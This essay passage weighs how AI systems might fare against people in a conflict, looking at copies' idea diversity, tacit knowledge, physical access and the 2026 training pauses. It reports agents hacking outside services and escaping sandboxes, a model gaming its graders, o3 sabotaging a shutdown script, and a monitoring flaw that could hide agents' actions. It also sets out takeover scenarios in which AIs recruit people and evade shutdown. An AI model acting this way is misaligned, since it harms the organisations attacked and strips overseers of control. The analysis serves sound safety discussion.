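Current numbers are much smaller. Anthropic reported in 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running on one of its internal platforms, roughly a ten-thousandth of Karnofsky's figure. Many such agents probably work on parts of the same job, so they resemble a large staff more than a population.

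Karnofsky admits that switching off servers would make things harder for the AIs, but he expects a large population of them to find machines that people can't easily shut down, for instance with the help of human allies. He also expects people to make most of the copies themselves, because it would be profitable. One of Hoel's readers similarly worries that people may gradually hand over decisions until the AI already controls most things.

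### The best of many ideas

More minds can do more work, but it is less obvious how much they add to invention. A side looking for a surprising plan needs one very good idea, so its chances depend on the quality of its best idea, however many mediocre ones it has.

The figures below are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose each person or copy proposes one idea for the same problem, and the quality of ideas follows a normal distribution with the same average and spread for people and copies. The expected quality of the best of n independent ideas is then a little less than √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the average, which grows very slowly with n.

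| Number of ideas | Correlation between them | Expected best, in standard deviations above the average |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | 3.9 |
| 1 million | 0 | 4.9 |
| 1 million | 0.75 | 2.4 |
| 300 million | 0.75 | 2.9 |
| 8 billion | 0.25 | 5.6 |
| 8 billion | 0 | 6.4 |

If a million AI copies compete with eight billion people, people have 8,000 times the numbers, but this makes their best idea only about 1.5 standard deviations better. The AI could match them if its average idea were 1.5 standard deviations above the human average, which is better than about 93% of human ideas. It could also match them with the same average if its ideas varied about 30% more, because a wider spread produces better best ideas as well as more bad ones.

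Correlation between the copies' ideas makes their expected best much worse. Suppose each idea's quality is the sum of a part that all the copies share and an independent part. If the correlation is ρ, the independent part accounts for a share 1 − ρ of the variance. Only this part differs between copies, so the expected best's lead over the average is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.75, that lead falls from 4.9 standard deviations to 2.4 for a million ideas, about the same as for 80 independent ones. The AI's average would then have to be 4 standard deviations above the human average to match eight billion independent people.

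But people aren't independent either, since they go to similar schools and read the same news. With a correlation of 0.25, their expected best falls to 5.6 standard deviations. Most of the eight billion will also never work on the problem. If 10,000 specialists do, with independent ideas, their expected best is 3.9, which is higher than that of a million copies correlated at 0.75 but lower than that of a million independent copies. In this example, how alike the copies are matters more than how many there are. Going from a million correlated copies to 300 million adds only half a standard deviation.

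The normal distribution may be the wrong choice, since it makes extremely good ideas extremely rare. The value of inventions and start-ups seems to have a fatter tail, with a few successes accounting for most of the total. If quality follows an exponential distribution, the best of eight billion ideas beats the best of a million by about 9 standard deviations (ln 8,000). If it follows a power law in which the share of ideas better than x falls as 1/x³, the best of eight billion is about 20 times as good as the best of a million. With fat tails, then, having more ideas helps far more than it does under a normal distribution, while a slightly better average helps little.

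Poor selection reduces the advantage of numbers. Somebody has to recognize the best idea, and nobody can read eight billion proposals carefully. Suppose again that quality is normally distributed, and that each side picks the idea it judges best. If a side's judgements have a correlation of r with real quality, the expected quality of its choice is r times the expected quality of its best idea. With r = 0.5 on both sides, people get 3.2 and a million independent copies get 2.4, so the AI would match people if its ideas were 0.8 better on average. If the AI's r were 0.8 and people's stayed at 0.5, its choice would be worth 3.9, and it would win even if its ideas were no better on average.

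A group of AI models can also fail to select the right answer when one of them has it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to 15 models. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer, so they easily outvoted a correct minority.

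### How alike the models' ideas are

The case for a high correlation comes mainly from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). They gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 language models, 50 times each, with settings meant to encourage variety. They then used a separate program to turn each answer into a list of numbers and score how similar two answers were, with 1 meaning identical. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. Most models compared time to a river when asked for a metaphor about it.

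A reanalysis by Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, makes these figures much less impressive. The original work compared them only with answers to unrelated requests, which have a similarity of about 0.11. Any two sensible answers to the same request will be closer than that. Schaeffer and colleagues found that pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a typical similarity of about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them were above 0.8. Pairs in the original data passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remained.

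Schaeffer and colleagues didn't find that the models were diverse, either. In their own sample of 750 metaphors for time from 15 newer models, 80.5% mentioned a river. But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and Jiang and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online but gave up because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

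*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that separate sessions with a model tend to produce less varied ideas than separate people do. It attributes this partly to fixation, in which early ideas constrain later ones, as also happens with people. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) suggests that a model's ideas for new products may be rated highly individually but span a narrower range as a set. In the illustration, that means a higher average and a higher correlation, which have opposite effects.

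Instructing models to be original helps somewhat. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to act as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid whatever most models would write. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify, but the effective number of different ideas showed no statistically significant increase. *IDEAFix* (2026) similarly found that prompting made individual ideas more novel, but the models' ideas as a whole stayed within a shared range.

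These similarity scores measure how much two texts resemble each other, so they are not the ρ of the illustration, even though some are close to 0.75. Two very similar plans can differ in the one detail that decides whether they work. Studies of errors come closer to measuring ρ because they compare answers with the truth. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three models from different companies for the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research. If those numbers are right, averaging the three models' forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only about 15%, while averaging forecasts from three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 reduces it by 53%.

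The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model, so two forecasters who knew nothing and said 50% every time would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular bias. The human range also comes from other tasks, and the models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) are now old. Still, a crowd of human forecasters was much more accurate than any of the three.

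*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer more often if they were more accurate models. This may be partly because the questions that good models still miss are the ones with a very tempting wrong answer. Still, the finding gives no reason to expect models to stop sharing mistakes as they improve.

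All these comparisons gave the same request to separate models or to separate sessions of one model. Copies in a real conflict would see different things and work on different parts of the problem, so their ideas might vary more. We don't know how much more, or what ρ should be for either side. The evidence supports the weaker conclusion that a million copies bring much less variety than a million people.

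### Coordination among people and among copies

Variety is only useful if good ideas reach those who need them, and among people they often spread slowly. In 1601 the English captain James Lancaster gave his sailors lemon juice, and they stayed much healthier than the crews of the other ships in his fleet. The Royal Navy did not begin to issue lemon juice to all its sailors until 1795. People communicate much faster now, but each person still has to read an idea, believe it and practise it.

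Incentives can be a bigger obstacle than communication. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that members of a large group often leave the work to others, because one member's effort hardly changes the result. A country that shut down its own AI systems to contain a dangerous one would bear the whole loss itself but share the benefit with everyone, including rivals who had kept theirs running. People do sometimes cooperate anyway. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign that eradicated smallpox. But that campaign took more than ten years, and smallpox couldn't recruit allies, as an AI might.

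Copies can share what they learn more easily than people can. A copy that finds a flaw in a program can send the others a working method, and a developer can train the lesson into the next version so that every copy starts with it. Karnofsky points out that AIs could coordinate with nothing more exotic than email accounts. In the route example, an attacker with many copies would find new routes faster and use them everywhere at once, while a defender with many copies would block a route everywhere soon after the first attack.

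Copies of a model might not all work together, because they can have different instructions and information. About 500 of the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents stayed out of the attack on Hugging Face. A plan is also harder to keep secret when more agents know about it. If each of 30,000 agents had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of giving a plan away, the chance that none of them did would be practically zero. But similarity would help the AI here, since copies that think alike may all keep quiet.

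Similarity makes the copies more vulnerable when someone finds a weakness. Suppose a forged order has a 50% chance of fooling any one guard, and an attacker has to fool 20. If the guards are people who judge independently, the chance of fooling them all is about one in a million. If they are identical copies that see the same message, it could be as high as 50%. Every copy of KataGo had the same blind spot for ring attacks, so a person who learned the trick on one could use it on any other. Crops of a single variety are vulnerable in the same way, and much of Ireland depended on one variety of potato when blight arrived in 1845.

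If every copy of an AI has the same weakness, its developer may be able to fix them all overnight with one update, while teaching a whole population to recognize forged messages takes years and never fully succeeds. But someone has to notice the weakness first, and the copies will have trouble noticing it because they all have the same blind spot.

People would presumably use AI copies too, which could let them share discoveries with some of the same speed. But if they relied on the same few models as their opponent, their AI advisers might overlook the same dangers, and Karnofsky warns that those advisers might even side with the opponent. An AI could make its copies more varied by training them on different data, but those copies would have more trouble sharing what they learned and might develop different goals.

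## Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is know-how that its holders can't fully state. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". AI copies can pass on almost anything that fits in a message, but people have never put much of their practical skill into words.

One of Polanyi's examples is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to tip over steers into the fall, and the turn brings the bicycle upright. In a steady turn the radius is v²/(g·tan θ), where v is the speed, θ the angle of lean and g the acceleration due to gravity. Hardly any cyclist knows this formula, and someone who had only memorized it would still fall off.

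If success in open conflict depends on skills like this, an AI that learned mostly from text might lack them, however inventive it was. Optimists could then narrow their premise that an AI can't follow people outside the rules of a game, and argue only that it might think of the right action without knowing how to carry it out.

### Three kinds of unstated skill

The sociologist Harry Collins argued in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) that Polanyi's term covers three kinds of knowledge. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could write down but haven't. Somatic tacit knowledge is what a body can do, like balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge comes from belonging to a society.

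Collins first met the relational kind in the early 1970s, when he studied laboratories trying to build a new type of laser. No team managed it from written sources alone. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of his book, he says the reason is often trivial. Someone is keeping a secret, or doesn't realize what the other person needs to be told.

A military unit's real habits are mostly tacit. The sentries may skip the last patrol on cold nights, and no manual will mention it. An AI trained only on text wouldn't know this, but one with the right recordings, such as location data, might. In January 2018 an Australian student noticed that soldiers' jogging routes showed the outlines of military bases in Syria and Afghanistan on a public map from the fitness app Strava.

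Sometimes even the experts don't know everything their process depends on. The United States made a secret material called Fogbank for its nuclear warheads until 1989. When it restarted production in the 2000s, engineers followed the old process and got a faulty product. They eventually found that the original material had depended on an impurity, which nobody had recorded because nobody knew it mattered. An AI that stole the complete files would have had the same problem.

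Repairing equipment in the field depends more on the body. A good mechanic can feel that a bolt is about to strip its thread, but a video of the repair shows only her hands, not the forces she feels. Collins thinks engineers could in principle build such skills into machines, but progress is slow. *LabVLA* (2026), a paper on training robots for laboratory work, tested its system on only four real benchtop tasks with one type of robot arm, and calls the remaining gap to a real laboratory substantial.

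An AI may not need hands-on skill itself if it can advise someone who can do the physical work. During the war in Ukraine, American specialists at a base in Poland talked Ukrainian troops through howitzer repairs over encrypted chats. The troops were already familiar with artillery, which probably helped a lot.

Reading a crowd depends on knowledge that a society holds collectively. A police officer has to judge whether a chant is a joke or a threat, and that depends on what the people there currently find funny or insulting. Collins holds that nobody can make this kind of knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", though he allows that some genius may one day explain it. In his example, a machine can do most of a master baker's work, but the society that eats the bread decides how much a loaf may vary and still count as good.

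Collins places collective knowledge in society rather than in any one person. *Personal or Collective Knowledge* (Taber, 2013), a review of the book, describes individuals in this account as parasites on what their society knows. A language model could perhaps be another such parasite, since it learns from what members of a society have written. Collins doubted this, and in *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018) he predicted that no computer would be fluent in a natural language unless it was fully embedded in human society. Language models now converse fluently without anything like a human upbringing, so text evidently carries more collective knowledge than he expected.

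Text and recordings still go out of date. A model trained on last year's protests may not know what a new slogan means. An officer from another city may not know either, and both can catch up by watching for a few days.

Collins also gives an example that suggests collective knowledge matters less in conflict. A martial artist could win by hitting the opponent over the head with a baseball bat, but other martial artists wouldn't accept that as a right move. In a war, their acceptance wouldn't matter. An AI with little sense of what people consider proper might constantly make social mistakes as a diplomat, but it could still fight. It would need collective knowledge mainly for persuading people and for passing as one of them.

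### Why outsiders' plans fail

The best-known account of what planners lose when they ignore local know-how is *Seeing Like a State* (1998), by the political scientist James C. Scott. He calls this know-how *metis*, a Greek word for practical cunning. His model case is the harbour pilot. A captain who has crossed an ocean hands the ship over to a pilot at the port because the pilot knows the local currents and sandbars, even though the captain may well be the better sailor everywhere else.

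In Scott's explanation of failed plans, a distant planner can't take in everything about a place, so the planner works from a simplified description, such as a map or a table of crop yields. The description leaves out what local people know and do informally. The planner then rebuilds the place to match the description, which removes the informal practices that had made the place work.

In Tanzania, for example, the government moved at least five million people into planned villages between 1973 and 1976. Officials often picked sites along roads, where they could easily reach people, and paid little attention to soil or water. Farmers ended up far from the fields they understood, and food production fell. Scott also describes strikes in which Paris taxi drivers stopped traffic just by obeying every rule in the traffic code. This worked because the city depended on drivers knowing which rules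 to bend.

Scott mostly chose disasters as his examples, and plenty of outsiders' plans have succeeded, including the eradication of smallpox. Traditional practice can also be wrong, as bloodletting was for centuries. His worst cases involved governments strong enough to ignore objections, so the plans failed partly because officials didn't listen. An AI could read every complaint from five million villagers, which no ministry could. But people who expected it to use what they said against them would have good reason to lie.

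### Novices in a laboratory

The best evidence on whether AI can supply practical skill comes from biology, where governments worry that AI could help untrained people make dangerous organisms. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* gives the sceptics' view that laboratory skill comes from mentors and relies on muscle and sense memory. But Harvard's Belfer Center holds that language models can substitute for know-how that used to take decades to gain.

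*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had hardly any laboratory experience. They worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that model the making of a virus, using harmless materials. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off.

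Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core sequence of three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is too small to be meaningful. Hong and colleagues had planned for rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without, and with so few successes the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all the tasks, an analysis they hadn't planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). The best guess is a modest benefit, but the data are compatible with no benefit or slight harm. People with AI did get further on average before they stopped.

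The sceptics can point out that both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because some techniques are easier to copy than to describe. But the results for growing cells count against them. Experts had expected this task to be hard without a mentor, because it requires sterile technique and the ability to recognise healthy cells, yet 55% of the people with only the internet managed it, as did 69% of those with AI. A motivated student with internet access and eight weeks to practise can apparently learn at least some tacit knowledge.

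*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), a reanalysis, also shows that flawed plans were a problem alongside poor hands-on skill. It examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one task. The original coding suggested that 56 people in the AI group had chosen suitable materials and that only 12 of them (21%) succeeded. The notebooks showed that just 29 had a plan that could have worked. If those are the right people to count, 41% succeeded at the hands-on part.

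That figure is probably too high for the group as a whole, since people who made a good plan may also have been more careful in the lab. But the planning was computer work, and the models had often given wrong advice about it, which was a failure of explicit knowledge. Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes, so a new trial might find a larger benefit. Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with those models yet.

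### Answering and doing

Language models had already outscored experts on written questions before the trial began. In 2025 Jasper Götting and colleagues wrote difficult questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, covering knowledge people usually gain by working in a lab. Expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%. The trial's participants could use o3 but still rarely finished.

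Much of the problem-solving is already done in a question of this kind, because its writer has noticed that something went wrong, picked out the relevant facts and left out the rest. A novice has to notice the problem, describe it, judge the advice and carry it out. Suppose, for illustration, that a novice has a 60% chance each of noticing a problem, describing it well enough and carrying out good advice. Even with an adviser who is never wrong, the novice would solve only 0.6³, or about 22%, of the problems.

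*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, predicts that AI advisers will help people with basic university training in biology more than complete novices, because those with training can ask precise questions and check the answers. It also reports a study of work done entirely on computers, where the model can have the same information as the novice. In that study, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet.

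Tests of AI in biology are getting closer to real lab work. *LABBench2* (2026) reports that models had nearly maxed out parts of an older set of biology tasks, so it introduces a much harder set. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* argues that tests built on images from published papers may not reflect how messy daily lab work is, and introduces 100 tasks with raw data. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), AI agents matched or beat experts on tasks that combine biology and software. One model also wrote instructions that a laboratory robot used to assemble DNA successfully.

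With robots, an AI doesn't have to rely on a novice's manual skill, but the equipment still has other people's know-how built into it. In *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, Buntz (2026) reports that GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 experiments, which a robotic laboratory carried out. The cost of making a protein fell to $422 per gram, from a previous best of $698. People chose the problem and set the limits. They also improved the ingredients at the same stage that GPT-5 gained internet access and data tools, so nobody can say exactly how much of the saving came from GPT-5.

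### What trained networks know

Machines now have tacit knowledge too. In 2018 Google researchers trained a network on photographs of the back of the eye. Given one man's photograph and one woman's, it could tell which was which about 97% of the time. Eye doctors hadn't known this was possible, and the researchers couldn't say exactly which features the network used.

Collins objects to saying that machines know things, because machines don't share our social life. But he also says that anyone who can ride a bicycle knows how to ride one, even if they don't know how they do it. In a conflict, a machine's ability matters to its opponent whether or not it counts as knowledge.

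A model may be no better at explaining its methods than a cyclist is at explaining how to balance. In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how one of the company's Claude models added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done this, the model described the standard school method of carrying the one.

Some of this know-how is about people. The versions of Leela that play without a queen or rook learned from practice which positions lead people to make mistakes. A broader example is Centaur, a language model that Marcel Binz and colleagues trained on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in psychology experiments. It predicted new participants' choices better than psychologists' own models did in nearly every experiment. Critics then found that it often did well even without the task instructions, so it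 may have learned the habits of people in experiments more than how people think. A frightened general is harder to predict than a participant in an experiment, and a model can't learn from what nobody recorded. Panda and Reddie note that wargame players bring professional beliefs that may never come up in an interview.

People, meanwhile, are poor at judging how much AI helps them. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks and randomly allowed AI tools on some of them. The programmers expected the tools to cut their time by 24%. They took 19% longer with the tools, but afterwards still believed they had been about 20% faster. In the laboratory trial, people with AI came to think it less helpful over the weeks, while people without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them.

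Tacit knowledge can improve with practice. The journalist who talked the AI shopkeeper Claudius into giving away its stock must have learned something about how it reacts. But a developer can replace a model overnight, and some of that experience then becomes useless. People's basic habits change much more slowly, so what an AI learns about them will probably stay useful longer.

People can also learn know-how from machines. Lisa Schut and colleagues at DeepMind extracted chess ideas from AlphaZero's network and showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated them. All four then did better on similar positions. The study was small and had no control group, but it suggests that people can learn ideas from examples even when neither they nor the machine can put those ideas into words.

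### Getting know-how from its owners

An AI that lacked local knowledge would have to get it from someone, and hiring can be quick. In 1966 American marines in Vietnam began to employ Viet Cong defectors, called Kit Carson Scouts, to find traps and likely ambush sites. The scouts had skills that would have taken the marines years to learn. But an employer without the skill has trouble checking the work. In 2009 a Jordanian doctor whom the CIA believed it had recruited against al-Qaeda blew himself up at a CIA base in Khost, Afghanistan, killing seven Americans.

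Observing is slower but depends less on trust. Hackers spent about a year inside the systems of Bangladesh's central bank before they tried to steal almost $1 billion in February 2016. They timed the transfers so that a weekend in Bangladesh, a weekend in New York and a holiday in the Philippines followed one another, and got away with $81 million. An AI could watch thousands of organizations at once and read far more of what it saw, but it would still have to wait for a yearly audit to happen.

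Persuasion is the most disputed way for an AI to acquire tacit knowledge. In a discussion on journalist Timothy B. Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, a reader asks what would stop an AI from persuading people to share what they know. Lee answers that important information is scattered in small pieces across a company or an industry, and that workers couldn't put some of it into words even if they wanted to. He doesn't expect an AI to collect it much faster than a person would. He thinks a company would notice if a stranger started asking employees oddly specific questions, and would warn them.

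Some arithmetic supports him. If each question has a 2% chance of being reported, the chance of no reports after 100 questions is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. But the reader replies that large organizations have a poor record against phishing, and a report only helps if somebody connects it with the others. Many employees also describe their work to chatbots every day without being asked, so an AI with access to those conversations wouldn't have to approach anyone as a stranger.

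### Home ground

Local knowledge seems likely to help defenders more than attackers. The people who run a power station know how it normally sounds, so they may notice tampering that an outsider thought would go unnoticed. The outsider's plan may also fail because of a detail that isn't on the station's drawings.

In the earlier example with two known routes, an attacker that found two secret routes a month succeeded 93% of the time against a defender that took a month to block each. Suppose half the attacker's new routes fail locally, and local people notice the others twice as fast. The attacker then has an average of 0.5 secret routes instead of 2, and its chance of success drops to 1 − e^(−0.5)/2, or about 70%. People who attack somewhere unfamiliar don't have this local knowledge, although they know the data centres that an AI would run on, because they built them.

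A patient attacker can take this advantage away. Rob Joyce, then head of the hacking unit at America's National Security Agency, told a conference in 2016 that his teams often got to know a network better than the people who designed or protected it. An intruder learns how the network really works, including where it differs from the design its owners tend to know.

Companies are also connecting AI systems to their email, files and machines, so if such a system attacked, it would already have information about many of the company's habits. Employees might know fewer of those habits by then, having left more of the work to AI. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave consultants ChatGPT for data science tasks outside their training. The consultants did better than colleagues without it, but when they later had to answer technical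 questions on their own, the study found no evidence that they had learned anything.

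## Physical access

Physical access means being able to move, build, seize or switch off things, directly or through others. Someone who knows how to repair a generator, for instance, still has to get to it. Physical access covers three abilities that don't always go together: acting on physical objects, keeping one's own supplies running, and cutting off the opponent's. For example, a besieged town can repair its walls and still run out of food, and a hacker may be able to black out a city without being able to lay a cable.

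### What each side needs

People depend on water, food, power and working institutions, and AI depends on chips, electricity, cooling and maintenance. The times below are rough.

| Side | Need | How long it can carry on without new supplies | How the other side could cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Cooling | Minutes | People can turn off the pumps |
| AI | Electricity | A day or two on backup generators | People run the grid and deliver the fuel |
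| AI | Maintenance | Months | Technicians can stay at home |
| AI | New chips | Years | People run the factories |
| People | Water | Days | An AI could attack the computers that control the pumps |
| People | Food | Days in shops, longer in warehouses | An AI could disrupt payments and deliveries |
| People | Electricity | Days, in hospitals with generators | An AI could attack the grid's control systems |
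| People | Institutions | No fixed limit | An AI could forge orders or persuade officials |

People can physically cut off everything an AI needs, whereas an AI has to reach people's supplies through computers or other people. People can also physically repair some damage done through computers. In December 2015, hackers opened circuit breakers at Ukrainian power companies and cut off more than 200,000 customers. Engineers drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand, and restored power within about six hours. They could do this only because they still knew how to run the substations manually.

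An AI's chips would probably outlast most of its other supplies. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, faulty chips or chip memory interrupted training about 220 times in 54 days. If every fault destroyed a chip, about 9% of the chips would fail each year, and 62% would still work after five years. Many of these faults can be repaired, so the loss is probably lower. An AI with a secure power supply could therefore last for years without a chip factory. To grow, it would need new chips, and the most advanced ones require machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, each with about 100,000 parts.

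Running a data centre also takes far fewer people than building one. OpenAI expects an 8-gigawatt site in Ohio to support 35,000 construction jobs but only 2,500 long-term operating jobs, or about 310 per gigawatt. To keep an existing site of that size running, an AI would have to replace or win over a few thousand people, plus those who supply the site's power.

### Building and testing

Optimists also point out that an invention is useless until someone has built and tested it. Replying to readers of Understanding AI, Timothy B. Lee says that a million AIs thinking 100 times faster than people could design a rocket much sooner, but somebody would still have to build and test it. Nobody can simulate a launch atom by atom, so every simulation leaves things out, and only a real test shows whether the omissions matter. A supplier may also send a part that doesn't match its specifications.

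SpaceX lost a rocket in August 2008 because of a problem its ground tests couldn't reveal. The first stage of its third Falcon 1 kept producing a little thrust after its new engine shut down, and it hit the second stage just after they separated. On the ground, air pressure had masked this thrust. SpaceX lengthened the pause before separation, and its next rocket reached orbit eight weeks later. A better engineer might have foreseen the problem, but any problem that engineer missed would still have caused a launch to fail.

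One of Lee's readers objects that nobody builds skyscrapers by watching prototypes collapse. Builders can avoid this because they have a long record of earlier buildings and can add large safety margins, but the designer of a completely new weapon has no such record. The reader's stronger point is that an AI could still run tests, many of them at once, and would only have to finish them before people could respond.

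Suppose a project needs 60 tests that take a month each. Run one after another, they take five years. Run in parallel at 20 sites, they take three months, provided the project can learn enough from only three rounds of results. If each test depends on the one before it, extra sites don't help. Twenty sites also need far more equipment and staff than one, which gives people more chances to notice the project.

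Building and testing would probably slow down an AI that relied on exotic new technology. They would be much less of a delay for one that used existing drones or malware, because known weapons already have a track record and malware is easy to test.

### The pauses of 2026

People can also switch AI systems off. In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work because of what their models had done or might do.

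| Company | What it stopped | Time from the start of the harm | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access | About nine days | It restored a restricted way to execute code, then reviewed the runs one by one |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks, and its largest planned run for longer | At least nine days | It restarted the largest run on 28 August |
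| OpenAI | Parts of the development and release of Astra | None, since this was a precaution | On 1 September it judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| Anthropic | Hacking tests of unreleased models, and riskier training environments for several weeks | About three months or more for the earliest tests | Most of the work had resumed by 31 August |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models, and its own internal use of them | Probably less than a day | It resumed on 1 October |

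The first two stops followed the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents nine days after it began. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents had hacked four other services. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that meeting the new security standards was very costly and delayed its research, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that some smaller experimental runs were still on hold in September.

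Anthropic took much longer to notice that its Claude models had got into real computer systems during hacking tests. It reported three such incidents on 30 July. OpenAI's disclosure had prompted the investigation that found them, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The tests dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

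OpenAI reacted much faster in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI paused training for 11 days, which means the pause began on 20 September. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) dates the incident to the same day.

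These pauses support the optimists, because the work stopped when the companies decided to stop it, even though stopping was expensive. Companies can also undo training. In February, Anthropic saw signs that Mythos Preview, then in training, was learning to fool its graders, so it discarded three days of training and restarted from an earlier copy. Being able to restart freely helped AI systems master games, but in this case only the people could do it.

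But nobody has reported that any of these models tried to resist being stopped, so the pauses don't show whether people could stop one that did. In a 2025 laboratory test, Palisade Research told several models to allow a shutdown while they worked through maths problems, and OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs. No model kept a technician away from a power switch, though, which is much harder than editing a script.

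A switch also doesn't help until someone knows to use it. Since July OpenAI has reviewed its models' past activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified this.

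Before resuming in October, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. They escaped and reached the live internet. OpenAI closed the gaps and says it found no route that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". A more capable agent might still find a harder route.

OpenAI now aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects something worrying. In the most serious cases, staff should pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that it's a false alarm. An agent that issues one command per second could issue 3,600 in that hour. OpenAI writes that safeguards have to work at the speed of the agents. Anthropic has built a classifier that blocks a suspicious action before it runs, and OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon. People would then still be able to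 shut agents down, but they would depend on AI systems to tell them when to do it.

So far the companies have made these decisions themselves. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the government of the delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). US Representative Lieu's office has publicised a proposed AI Kill Switch Act.

Leaving companies to decide whether to pause is risky because pausing costs them money. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. In mid-August, Anthropic was still saying that its safeguards, if followed, made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by early September Anthropic had become the second leading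 company to reveal a pause.

### Acting through other people

An AI without a body can still get people to act for it in the physical world. In an appendix to his Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky describes how AIs that had turned against people might set up a "headquarters" safe from shutdown. They could recruit someone to rent a building and servers, so that everything officially belonged to a person. They could also take over a company's servers while appearing to still do the company's work. A headquarters might in time become strong enough that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small countries.

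Karnofsky calls this speculative. Lee doubts that AIs would be good at recruiting people. He argues that people are easiest to persuade when they know and trust the speaker, and that talking face to face works better than a phone call, which works better than text. An AI starts with no friends and can't meet anyone in person.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI persuades people through text. Participants rated a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI for a median of 14 minutes without being told which, then rated the policy again. The human persuaders could earn bonuses, and the debaters among them had also chosen the topics and researched them in advance.

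| Human persuaders | How much further the AI moved opinions, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of an online persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after eight hours of coaching with the AI | 4.1 |
| Coached debaters, against an AI held to human speed and message length | 0.0 |

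The AI's advantage came from how much it wrote. It answered almost at once with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but only 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Conversations with more claims tended to be more persuasive, and inaccurate claims seemed to work about as well as accurate ones. People guarding an AI could therefore remove much of this advantage by limiting how fast and how much it can write.

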